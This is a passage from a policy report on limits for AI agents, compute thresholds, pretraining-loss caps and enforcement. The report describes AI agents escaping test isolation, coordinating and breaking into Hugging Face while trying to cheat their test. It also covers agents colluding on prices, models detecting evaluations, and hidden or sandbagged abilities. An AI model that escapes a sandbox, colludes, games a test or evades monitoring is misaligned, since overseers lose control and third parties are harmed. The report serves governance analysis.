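The ceilings on chips and weights restrict spending only because each agent also has a $100 limit. Without that limit, 20,000 agents could spend whatever the accounts allowed, since approving a large payment takes very few tokens. A limit on chips restricts the number of agents (n) and a limit on each agent restricts how much it can spend (q), so the two together restrict total spending much more than either does alone.

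A computer's capacity already limits how many agents can run on it, but this is a weak limit on anyone who can rent more machines. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which teams of agents first shared one computer. The computer reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power. The researchers then gave each agent its own virtual machine and ran 1,000 agents.

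### Counting together what belongs together

The usual answer to splitting is to add up the pieces, but somebody has to know which pieces to add:

| Limit on | Way round it | Usual answer | What the answer requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent | Start new instances | One allowance for all agents with the same principal | A reliable link from agent to principal |
| Account | Open more accounts, perhaps under false names | Check identities and link related accounts | Data on payments and timing |
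| Weights | Use a fine-tuned or distilled variant | Count every model that derives from the original | Proof of where a model came from |
| Chips | Rent from several companies or pool chips with others | Add up everything each customer uses | Records from every provider |
| Firm | Use affiliates or new companies | Count everything under common control | Knowledge of who controls whom |

A limit on the number of agents has the opposite weakness, because it rewards merging. A company that may run only ten agents can have each one work longer and handle more tasks. Limiting the total across all agents avoids both problems, if someone can measure it.

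Engineers can also merge two models by combining their weights into one file. EU guidelines add up the training compute of both models, and a ceiling on use could similarly count the merged model's use against both original models' allowances. Otherwise, a developer could gain a new allowance with every merger.

Courts and regulators have the most experience with companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan list four techniques for dealing with owners who split a business to avoid a rule. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a sham company and hold its owners responsible, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law sometimes treats several companies as a single employer if they operate as one, and banking regulators look at who actually controls a bank. The first two usually apply only after something has gone wrong, so a daily cap would need something closer to the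 banking approach. SB 53 already uses control this way by adding affiliates' revenue to a developer's own.

But agents can coordinate without a common owner. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents played competing sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

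If each of those agents had worked for a different shop, a regulator looking for common control would have found up to eight unrelated companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also count related companies "acting in concert", which could help if the shops had some connection. That standard would be much harder to apply to unconnected companies whose agents happen to reach the same strategy.

### Distillation

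Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, bypasses a limit on the stronger model's weights without anyone copying them. Comparing the two sets of weights may reveal no connection.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 each, which many ordinary customers probably exceed. A limit on each account would have had to be very strict to stop the campaigns, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

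Anthropic says it traced the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But when Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

One company's records may not be enough. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named three more developers: Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across several providers so that no single provider would notice, and their software switches to another route when a provider blocks them. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*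 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a common and neutral technique. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and often legitimate, but complains that these developers used false accounts and broke its terms.

Distillation could also undercut American export controls on chips, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), because Chinese developers can draw on the abilities of models they could not easily train themselves. Anthropic replies that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips too, so the controls also limit distillation. Both points can be true, because distillation can reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given level of ability, but not to zero. Outsiders can't easily tell how large the reduction is.

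### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer count the tokens that all copies use, lower the limit on that total, or switch off the copies on other people's machines. A website can delete the file and a court can forbid people to share it, but the copies people have already downloaded remain, and anyone with one of them can make a thousand more at almost no cost.

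Theft has the same effect, except that the thief has a reason to hide the file and the developer may not know it is gone. In both cases, the limit on the weights can't be enforced, because nobody can count the tokens. The person running the model can also remove any limit that depended on their own software. Only the limits on hardware and the people using it remain. A payment company can still refuse a suspicious transfer, and a cloud company can still cut off a customer. Someone with their own chips and no need to pay anybody would avoid both.

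Even a very strict chip limit would leave room for a sizeable team of agents. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At ten agents per chip, they could run 160 agents, although the largest models would need several chips to run one copy.

Distillation can make an ability just as hard to recall. Banning the false accounts stops a rival from collecting more answers, but it doesn't remove what the rival's model has already learned. If the rival then publishes its weights, the ability spreads just as it would if the original developer had published its own.

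### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best public account of how many took part. On 8 July, OpenAI started test runs that launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to be isolated from the others. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

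Those 1,200 were at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI had launched, so isolation seems to have held for the great majority. But most agents that were in contact with each other joined the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly took part.

METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Recruiters within the group looked for agents with little budget left, since they had less to lose. A budget for each agent therefore did not restrain the group, and may even have made some agents more willing to take risks for it.

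METR is less certain how much the coordination helped overall. The agents mainly aimed to find a general way to cheat on the test, and they had not found one by 13 July. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts, so some of the detailed figures are rough.

Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. This suggests that such a group can depend on a few of its members. METR doesn't know why the runs ended, so the drop isn't evidence that a deliberate time limit worked.

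The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so a limit on a single set of weights would not have covered some of the agents. A limit on OpenAI as a whole would have covered them all, and no one would have had to prove that they were under common control.

### Many small models or one large one

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law shouldn't assume that dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one full-size model just because each took less computation to train. Researchers have begun to measure how ability changes with the number of agents, but the results depend heavily on whether adding agents also adds computing power.

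*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the computing budget held constant. Compared with a single agent, teams did up to 80.8% better on a financial task that was easy to divide, and up to 70% worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could already get more than about 45% of a task right. The journal version is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

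This somewhat strengthens the case for limits on chips, because a company that divides a fixed amount of computing power among more agents may gain a lot on some tasks but will do worse on others.

Teams of agents often do better when they also get more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, a research system built from several Claude agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on one of Anthropic's internal tests, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), token use grew with the square of the team's size, while performance rose and then fell. At that rate, ten times as many tokens would support only about three times as many agents.

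Another reason for diminishing returns is that copies of one model tend to think alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard statistical formula to estimate how many independent opinions a team really contains:

Effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of agents, and ρ (rho) measures how closely their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. A team of 30 is equivalent to about 1.9 independent agents if ρ is 0.5, and to barely more than one if ρ is 0.97. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 agents that debated with one another produced no more variety in their answers than a single agent. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

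*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that mixing different models helped, and that mixed teams could grow larger before the gains levelled off. This is a problem for limits on weights, because a mixed team can gain more from its size while dividing its use among several models, each with its own allowance.

Variety matters most when all the agents are trying to answer the same question. It matters much less when they can divide the work, because identical agents can still search different places. In one such task from Anthropic's August experiments, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and shared what they learned. With the Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million.

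The gap is smaller than it looks because about half of the 266 flaws were in parts of the code where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the parts that both groups searched, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Using more agents and more tokens therefore uncovered more flaws, but it is unclear how much the coordination added.

The same experiment offers some evidence on Ball and Ramakrishnan's question. A coordinated team using the less capable Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. If the number of flaws found rose in proportion to the number of agents, it would take about 290 Opus agents to match the 45 agents that used Mythos Preview. This estimate is rough, because the weaker model might never find the hardest flaws, however many copies ran. But if those were not the flaws that mattered, hundreds of weaker agents could be as dangerous as the 45 stronger ones.

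The largest team's result is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof, published in September, that dozens of agents produced in 11 days. Martin reports that 1,000 agents later produced a proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast, with a third of the output tokens. But the second team had a newer model, different tools and 47 results already proved by the first, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from its size.

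Newer models may also be better at working together. When Anthropic had teams of agents build a computer game, the share of finished work that made it into the final program fell as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, steeply for two older models. Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the test, had most of its work accepted even though its agents often edited the same files. All the games were bad, but the result suggests that limits based on how poorly today's agents cooperate could soon be out of date.

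### What a limit on each agent still does

A limit on each agent can slow harm down even if it doesn't limit the total. The 45 agents that found 266 flaws used about 600,000 tokens each. If each agent had been limited to 100,000 tokens a day, the same work would have taken them about six days. An attacker could finish in one day with 270 agents, but would first have to start them and find somewhere to run them.

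Such a limit also contains the damage from ordinary accidents. If 1% of the 100,000 agents in the example malfunction and spend all they can, the company loses $100,000 that day. Without individual limits, one faulty agent could spend everything in the account.

This protection is weaker when copies make the same mistake at the same time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their version of a project. In another, agents flooded a shared job queue with automatic requests, so that in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. If all 100,000 spending agents made the same mistake on the same day, the possible loss would again be $10 million.

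The last benefit is that getting around the limit can leave evidence. Someone who needs thousands of accounts has to pay for them and keep them working, and shared payments and timing helped Anthropic connect the false ones. This only works if somebody looks at the accounts together, because a company that checks them one at a time may mistake a large operation for many ordinary customers.

Deployers can also copy their safeguards along with their agents. In the 1,000-agent experiment, every agent worked without internet access, and a separate AI system checked each command and file edit before it ran. A deployer that can afford 1,000 agents can probably afford to check them all, but a deployer that wants to evade a limit has no reason to run those checks.

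### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would give teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same model, tools and starting material. One version would hold total tokens constant across team sizes, and another would hold tokens per agent constant. Researchers should include some tasks that are easy to divide and some that aren't, and run potentially dangerous ones in a secure test environment. They should repeat all of it with communication between agents blocked, and with small models in place of large ones.

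If larger teams of agents did no better than smaller ones on the same total number of tokens, a limit on total computing power would be enough, and regulators could largely ignore the number of agents. If larger teams did much better, regulators would also need to limit how many agents can work together. If blocking communication between agents removed most of the gain, keeping them apart would be more useful than counting them. If many small models matched a large one on dangerous tasks, a rule that exempts small models would need to change.

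Regulators also need to know how well they can add up the accounts and chips that one operator has spread across companies. They could hire testers to open 1,000 accounts with several AI companies and rent chips through a few new firms, then check how much of the operation the companies link together. A cap on an operator's total would be credible only if the companies linked most of the operation.

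## Whether the triggers measure what matters

Adding up what an operator uses helps only if the total rises with the danger. The main trigger in both SB 53 and the AI Act is training compute, which is not harmful in itself. The laws are based on the assumptions that more compute means a more capable model and that a more capable model means more risk. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### Compute as a first filter

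*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the standard case for using training compute as the trigger. It starts from *scaling laws*, the regular pattern in which a model's prediction errors shrink as its developer uses more computation to train it. Smaller errors usually come with greater ability. A more capable model is more useful to criminals, and more people rely on it, so its failures do more damage.

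Compute is also convenient to measure. A developer can estimate it before training, and a cloud company can confirm the figure without reading anyone's code. Because computation costs money, the trigger mostly spares small firms. A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which should still serve the regulator's purpose.

But Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter. A developer that crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards the model needs. They call compute a crude proxy for ability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

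Sara Hooker, who ran a research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute is too crude a measure even for much of this work. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer based on Hooker's paper, points out that better data, new model designs and fine-tuning can all improve a model with little extra computation. It cites Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta that outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

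This comparison exaggerates the problem because it uses model size rather than training compute. Meta trained the small model on about four times as much text, so by the 6 × P × D formula the gap in compute was only about fivefold. Still, a proxy that ranks two models in the wrong order despite a fivefold gap isn't very good.

Ability is also an imperfect guide to risk, which depends on what a model has learned and how people use it as well. Executive Order 14110 partly allowed for this by setting a general threshold of 10^26 operations but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models that use biological sequence data.

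Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a first filter. If it catches a harmless model, the developer loses little more than the cost of some tests. This is a good answer to the problem of false alarms, but a poor one when the filter misses a dangerous model, because nobody then has to test that model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that the thresholds can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1 showed that a model can do better by thinking for longer, so a developer can train a smaller model and use the saved compute to run it. Customers may get equally good answers from a model that took less compute to train, and neither law's compute threshold counts the compute used to run it.

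### What goes into the count

Even people who accept the trigger can disagree about which operations to count. Suppose a developer reports the following work on one model:

| Work | Operations | Do the EU guidelines count it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main training run | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training a smaller model that the developer then enlarged | 1 × 10^24 | Probably, as with merged models |
| Generating synthetic training data | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes, unless the data is public |
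| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Abandoned runs | 3 × 10^24 | No, if only the staff learned from them |
| Training a larger model whose answers it distilled | 4 × 10^25 | No |

If only the main run counts, the model's compute is well below the EU threshold. Under the Commission's rules, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If everything counted, the total would be 5.4 × 10^25, nine times the compute of the main run.

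Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run. They argue that scaling laws describe that run, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that developers fine-tune a model too often to keep measuring it. They also think the exact method isn't critical while the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error in the count equals about two months of growth, but a ninefold disagreement equals 19 months.

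Their view was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. This also means that the usual formula for training compute, 6 × P × D (P is parameters and D is training tokens), can undercount. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a model writes 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best ten, writing takes 200 units of computation and training takes 60. Applying the formula to the ten answers would count only 60 of the 260 units, less than a quarter.

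*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes seven principles for rules that are hard to game, don't discourage safety work and give consistent results across companies. It advises counting abandoned runs, which would raise the Commission's total for the invented project to 1.4 × 10^25. But a developer that tried many ideas that each took little compute, and dropped most of them, would then look more dangerous than one whose first idea happened to work.

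Distilled models are the hardest case. Counting all of the larger "teacher" model's training compute toward every small model distilled from it would put many weak models over the threshold, but counting none of it would ignore the ability the small models gained from the teacher. A regulator could instead test small models whose teacher is already over the threshold, without having to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count toward each one.

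### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some had taken far fewer. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

McCandlish thinks much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs don't get much bigger. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, from the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026), also reports the comment that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If so, the trigger did not cover the models behind one of the year's most serious AI incidents.

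The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 operations for a single training run. He thinks it would still need a lot of computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

SB 53 could still cover Anthropic despite the disclosure, because one model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law, and "most" leaves room for several. Vladimir Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Fable and Mythos having used more. But SB 53 requires a published report only for each new model above the threshold, so a developer could release one of the best models in the world without having to publish a report on it.

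McCandlish's statement that people have often overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses to train its models also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify training compute. A cloud company could have checked the number of chips and hours, but researchers had to work from prices, speeds and rumours, and they got it wrong. McCandlish also said that publishing even this rough figure put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, so other developers may not publish theirs.

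### The quarrel over 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 with its threshold of 10^26 as a starting point, and since June it has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for federal law. McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower figure, 10^25 operations, would burden small companies, while rich companies could easily afford to comply and so gain an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued on 30 November that leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St., Sacks had earlier accepted that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill might be reasonable for true frontier companies.

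Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure cast doubt on the figure of 10^27. If some models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations, they exceeded a threshold of 10^25 by less than a factor of ten. Sacks may still be right about the largest models, or about next year's.

The worry about small firms is better founded. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. A law with no other condition would cover every start-up that did such a run. Anthropic's June proposal avoids this with its revenue and spending conditions. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the draft bill translates that proposal into legislative language (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). So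 the argument should be about whether the bill keeps those conditions and how high it sets them.

The number of models each threshold would catch is uncertain. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. These forecasts rely on public estimates of compute, so the disclosure is a reason to lower them, especially the second. The paper also considers a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. This would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year, but applying it would require knowing the size of the largest run, which is usually secret.

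### How fast a threshold ages

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much ability a given amount of training compute buys. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that it rises about sixfold a year. If that continues, the compute needed to match a model that took 10^26 operations falls like this:

Compute needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

The compute needed to match the older model drops below 10^25 operations after a little over 15 months. A developer could then match that model while staying under both Anthropic's proposed threshold and California's higher one.

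Some estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher for developers that are catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, tracks how the least compute any model had needed to reach a given test score fell between 2023 and 2025. It puts the yearly gain at roughly 16 to 60 times. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train could then be matched with 10^25 after about ten months at the lower rate, or less than seven at the higher. A follower can plausibly improve faster than a leader because it can copy methods that already work and train on a better model's answers.

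The table shows how many H100s would be needed to match the older model in 100 days:

| Time since the first model | At 6 times a year | At 60 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 6 months | 12,000 | 3,700 |
| 1 year | 4,800 | 480 |
| 2 years | 800 | 8 |

The last figure is hard to believe, and the 60-fold rate probably can't last that long. But even the slower rate is a problem for limits based on chip counts. MIRI's draft treaty allows 16 unmonitored H100s. At the slower rate, that allowance would have to fall below three after a year to keep the ability people could produce with it constant. If it stayed at 16, the chips' owner could match the 10^26 model after about four years.

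On LessWrong, backslashN drew a similar conclusion about Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that this year's methods are about three times as efficient. Matching it would then still take 10^26 operations, or 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, which is far more than a few hidden servers could provide.

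Chip limits also slow the drift, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. A strict enough treaty would therefore go out of date more slowly than these figures suggest, but nobody knows by how much.

A law could adjust for the drift by using *effective compute*, which multiplies the operations by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations made one year after that date would count as 1.8 × 10^26 at the sixfold rate and 1.8 × 10^27 at the 60-fold rate. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. A tenfold disagreement about the multiplier makes it nearly useless as a legal test.

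Rising efficiency is a reason to lower the compute threshold every year, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are fairly safe, and as training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies. The same trend therefore makes a fixed threshold too high to serve its purpose and too low to exclude small companies. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, which is a good argument for combining compute with something else.

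### A common limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different measure on 22 November, *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave a probability p to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln(p). Researchers average this over a large sample of text the model hasn't seen. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity* is the same measurement on another scale.

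*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models' perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. The proposed "common limits", quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), would be based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit would be a true cap, though a voluntary one, and developers couldn't get round it with better algorithms.

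Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November was at 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the company's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. If that continues, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. However, OpenAI measures the loss on a small sample of its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change might be an artefact.

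Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning. The figures that 机器之心 gives for four OpenAI models show how much this matters. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
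| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The relationship between loss and score also varies within Anthropic's Fable series. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and the company's best internal model in November, the loss fell six times as much, but the score rose by only 6.9 points.

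Kaplan also worries that developers could make their models' loss look worse on purpose. For example, they could change the final stage of pretraining, then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z. An auditor would spot that trick, but might struggle to tell whether a developer had chosen an unusual training method to raise the loss.

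Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. On a scale where lower is better, scores ran from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly admits, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining also creates a risk, because it lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

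Comparing companies' models is difficult too, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the next word a 25% chance. One treats the word as a single token, so its loss is 1.39 per token. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, so its loss is 0.69 per token, although the two predictions are equally good. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

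They also worry about *overhang*, progress that builds up unused. If developers kept improving their algorithms while the cap held, someone could steal the improvements, or a company could jump ahead as soon as the cap ended. They still support the proposal because it would slow development and people could amend it later.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies, and the proposal mentions other measurements. The two companies therefore disagree less than their exchange suggests. Loss seems more useful to regulators as an early warning that a more capable model is coming than as the only test of which models to allow.

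### Testing ability directly

A capability test comes closer to measuring what regulators care about, and it works whether a model's ability came from more chips, better data or distillation. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of tested ability, along with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. A company would find it harder to lower its score on a general index unnoticed, because it would have to make its product worse or lie.

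That argument is weaker for narrow dangers. Few customers want help designing a virus, so a developer could hide that ability at little commercial cost. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. And testing can only begin once a model exists, by which time its developer's staff may already be using it. For this reason, Heim and Koessler rule out capability tests as a first filter, but would use them to decide what happens after that filter.

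Research spending avoids this delay and is much easier to audit than ability, but it measures what a company could afford to build rather than what it has built. The number of agents is a poor trigger without some measure of what each agent can do. In Anthropic's security experiment, teams of the same size found very different numbers of flaws depending on the model they used.

| Quantity | When it is available | Main blind spot | Who outside the company can check it |
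| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Better methods and longer reasoning | A cloud company, or an auditor with the chip records |
| Pretraining loss | During the main run | Reinforcement learning | An evaluator with the unfinished model and secret test data |
| Tested ability | Once a version can run | Hidden or untested abilities | Anyone with full access to the model |
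| Research spending | From budgets and accounts | Efficient developers | A financial auditor |
| Number of agents | While they run | What each agent can do | Someone with the operator's logs |

Outsiders without special access can check almost none of these triggers. They can partly check tested ability, because the public can test a released model, though its safeguards may hide some of what it can do. Loss is probably the hardest to check, since companies rarely let outsiders use a model at the stage when loss is measured. Spending and rented computing power are easier to check because accountants and cloud companies already keep records of them.

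Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk staff. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that these evaluators monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as models' performance. Both would be difficult to turn into a legal trigger, because a company has to choose what counts as AI doing the work.

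A law could use these quantities in sequence. Companies would have to let evaluators in if they passed a threshold for either compute or research spending. The evaluators would use loss to judge when to expect a big change, and test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. This would still miss a developer that built a capable model with little compute and little research spending, so a regulator would need the power to extend the law to a company whose released model did surprisingly well.

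### A study that would settle it

Researchers need all of these numbers for the same models, and no public source has them. Several developers could give an independent group the training compute, pretraining loss and total development cost of, say, 40 models released since 2023, including some small and distilled ones. The group would count compute the same way for every model, measure loss on text it keeps secret, and test each model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws, with safeguards off and access to the best available tools.

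It could then check how often each quantity would have missed one of the ten most dangerous models, and how quickly the best threshold went out of date. If compute missed very few with yearly updates to the threshold, Heim and Koessler's first filter would be good enough. If it missed several, and spending missed them too, the law would have to start by testing every widely available or heavily funded model, despite the cost.

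Two smaller experiments would test whether the measures still work when people have a reason to cheat. In the first, three accounting teams could separately calculate the compute for one model, to see whether their figures agree within the 30% that the EU allows. In the second, a developer could ask some of its engineers to build a model that has a poor loss or a low test score but recovers its full ability after a little more training. If they did this with little effort and the auditors didn't notice, the measure they manipulated shouldn't be used as a limit on its own.

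## Who can enforce each limit, and who escapes it

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, nearly four months after the company admitted the agents were its own. A court can make a company pay or change how it works, but it acts far too slowly to stop such an attack. The enforcers that can act within seconds are mostly private companies, and they can usually only turn an agent away.

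| Limit on | Who can notice a breach | Who can stop it, and how fast | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent | The deployer, or the service the agent is using | The service or a payment company, in seconds if the check is automatic | Usually a refused request or a closed account |
| Weights | The developer or an outside tester | The developer, within hours, but only for copies it hosts | In the EU, a recall and a fine of up to 3% of turnover |
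| Hardware | Cloud companies, chip sellers and customs officers | A cloud company can end a job in minutes, but tracing smuggled chips can take years | Lost access, seizure or prosecution |
| Firm | Its staff, auditors, and regulators who can see its records | A regulator or court, usually after months | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, or the same EU fine |

Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI realised only some days later that its tests were the source, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face didn't need to know whose agents they were, but it could only lock them out of its own servers. OpenAI could have switched the agents off, but OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's Office's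 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. People have given several different reasons for this. We can check them against the four kinds of incident in AGORA's copy of the statute:

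| Kind of incident | Did the July break-in qualify? |
| --- | --- |
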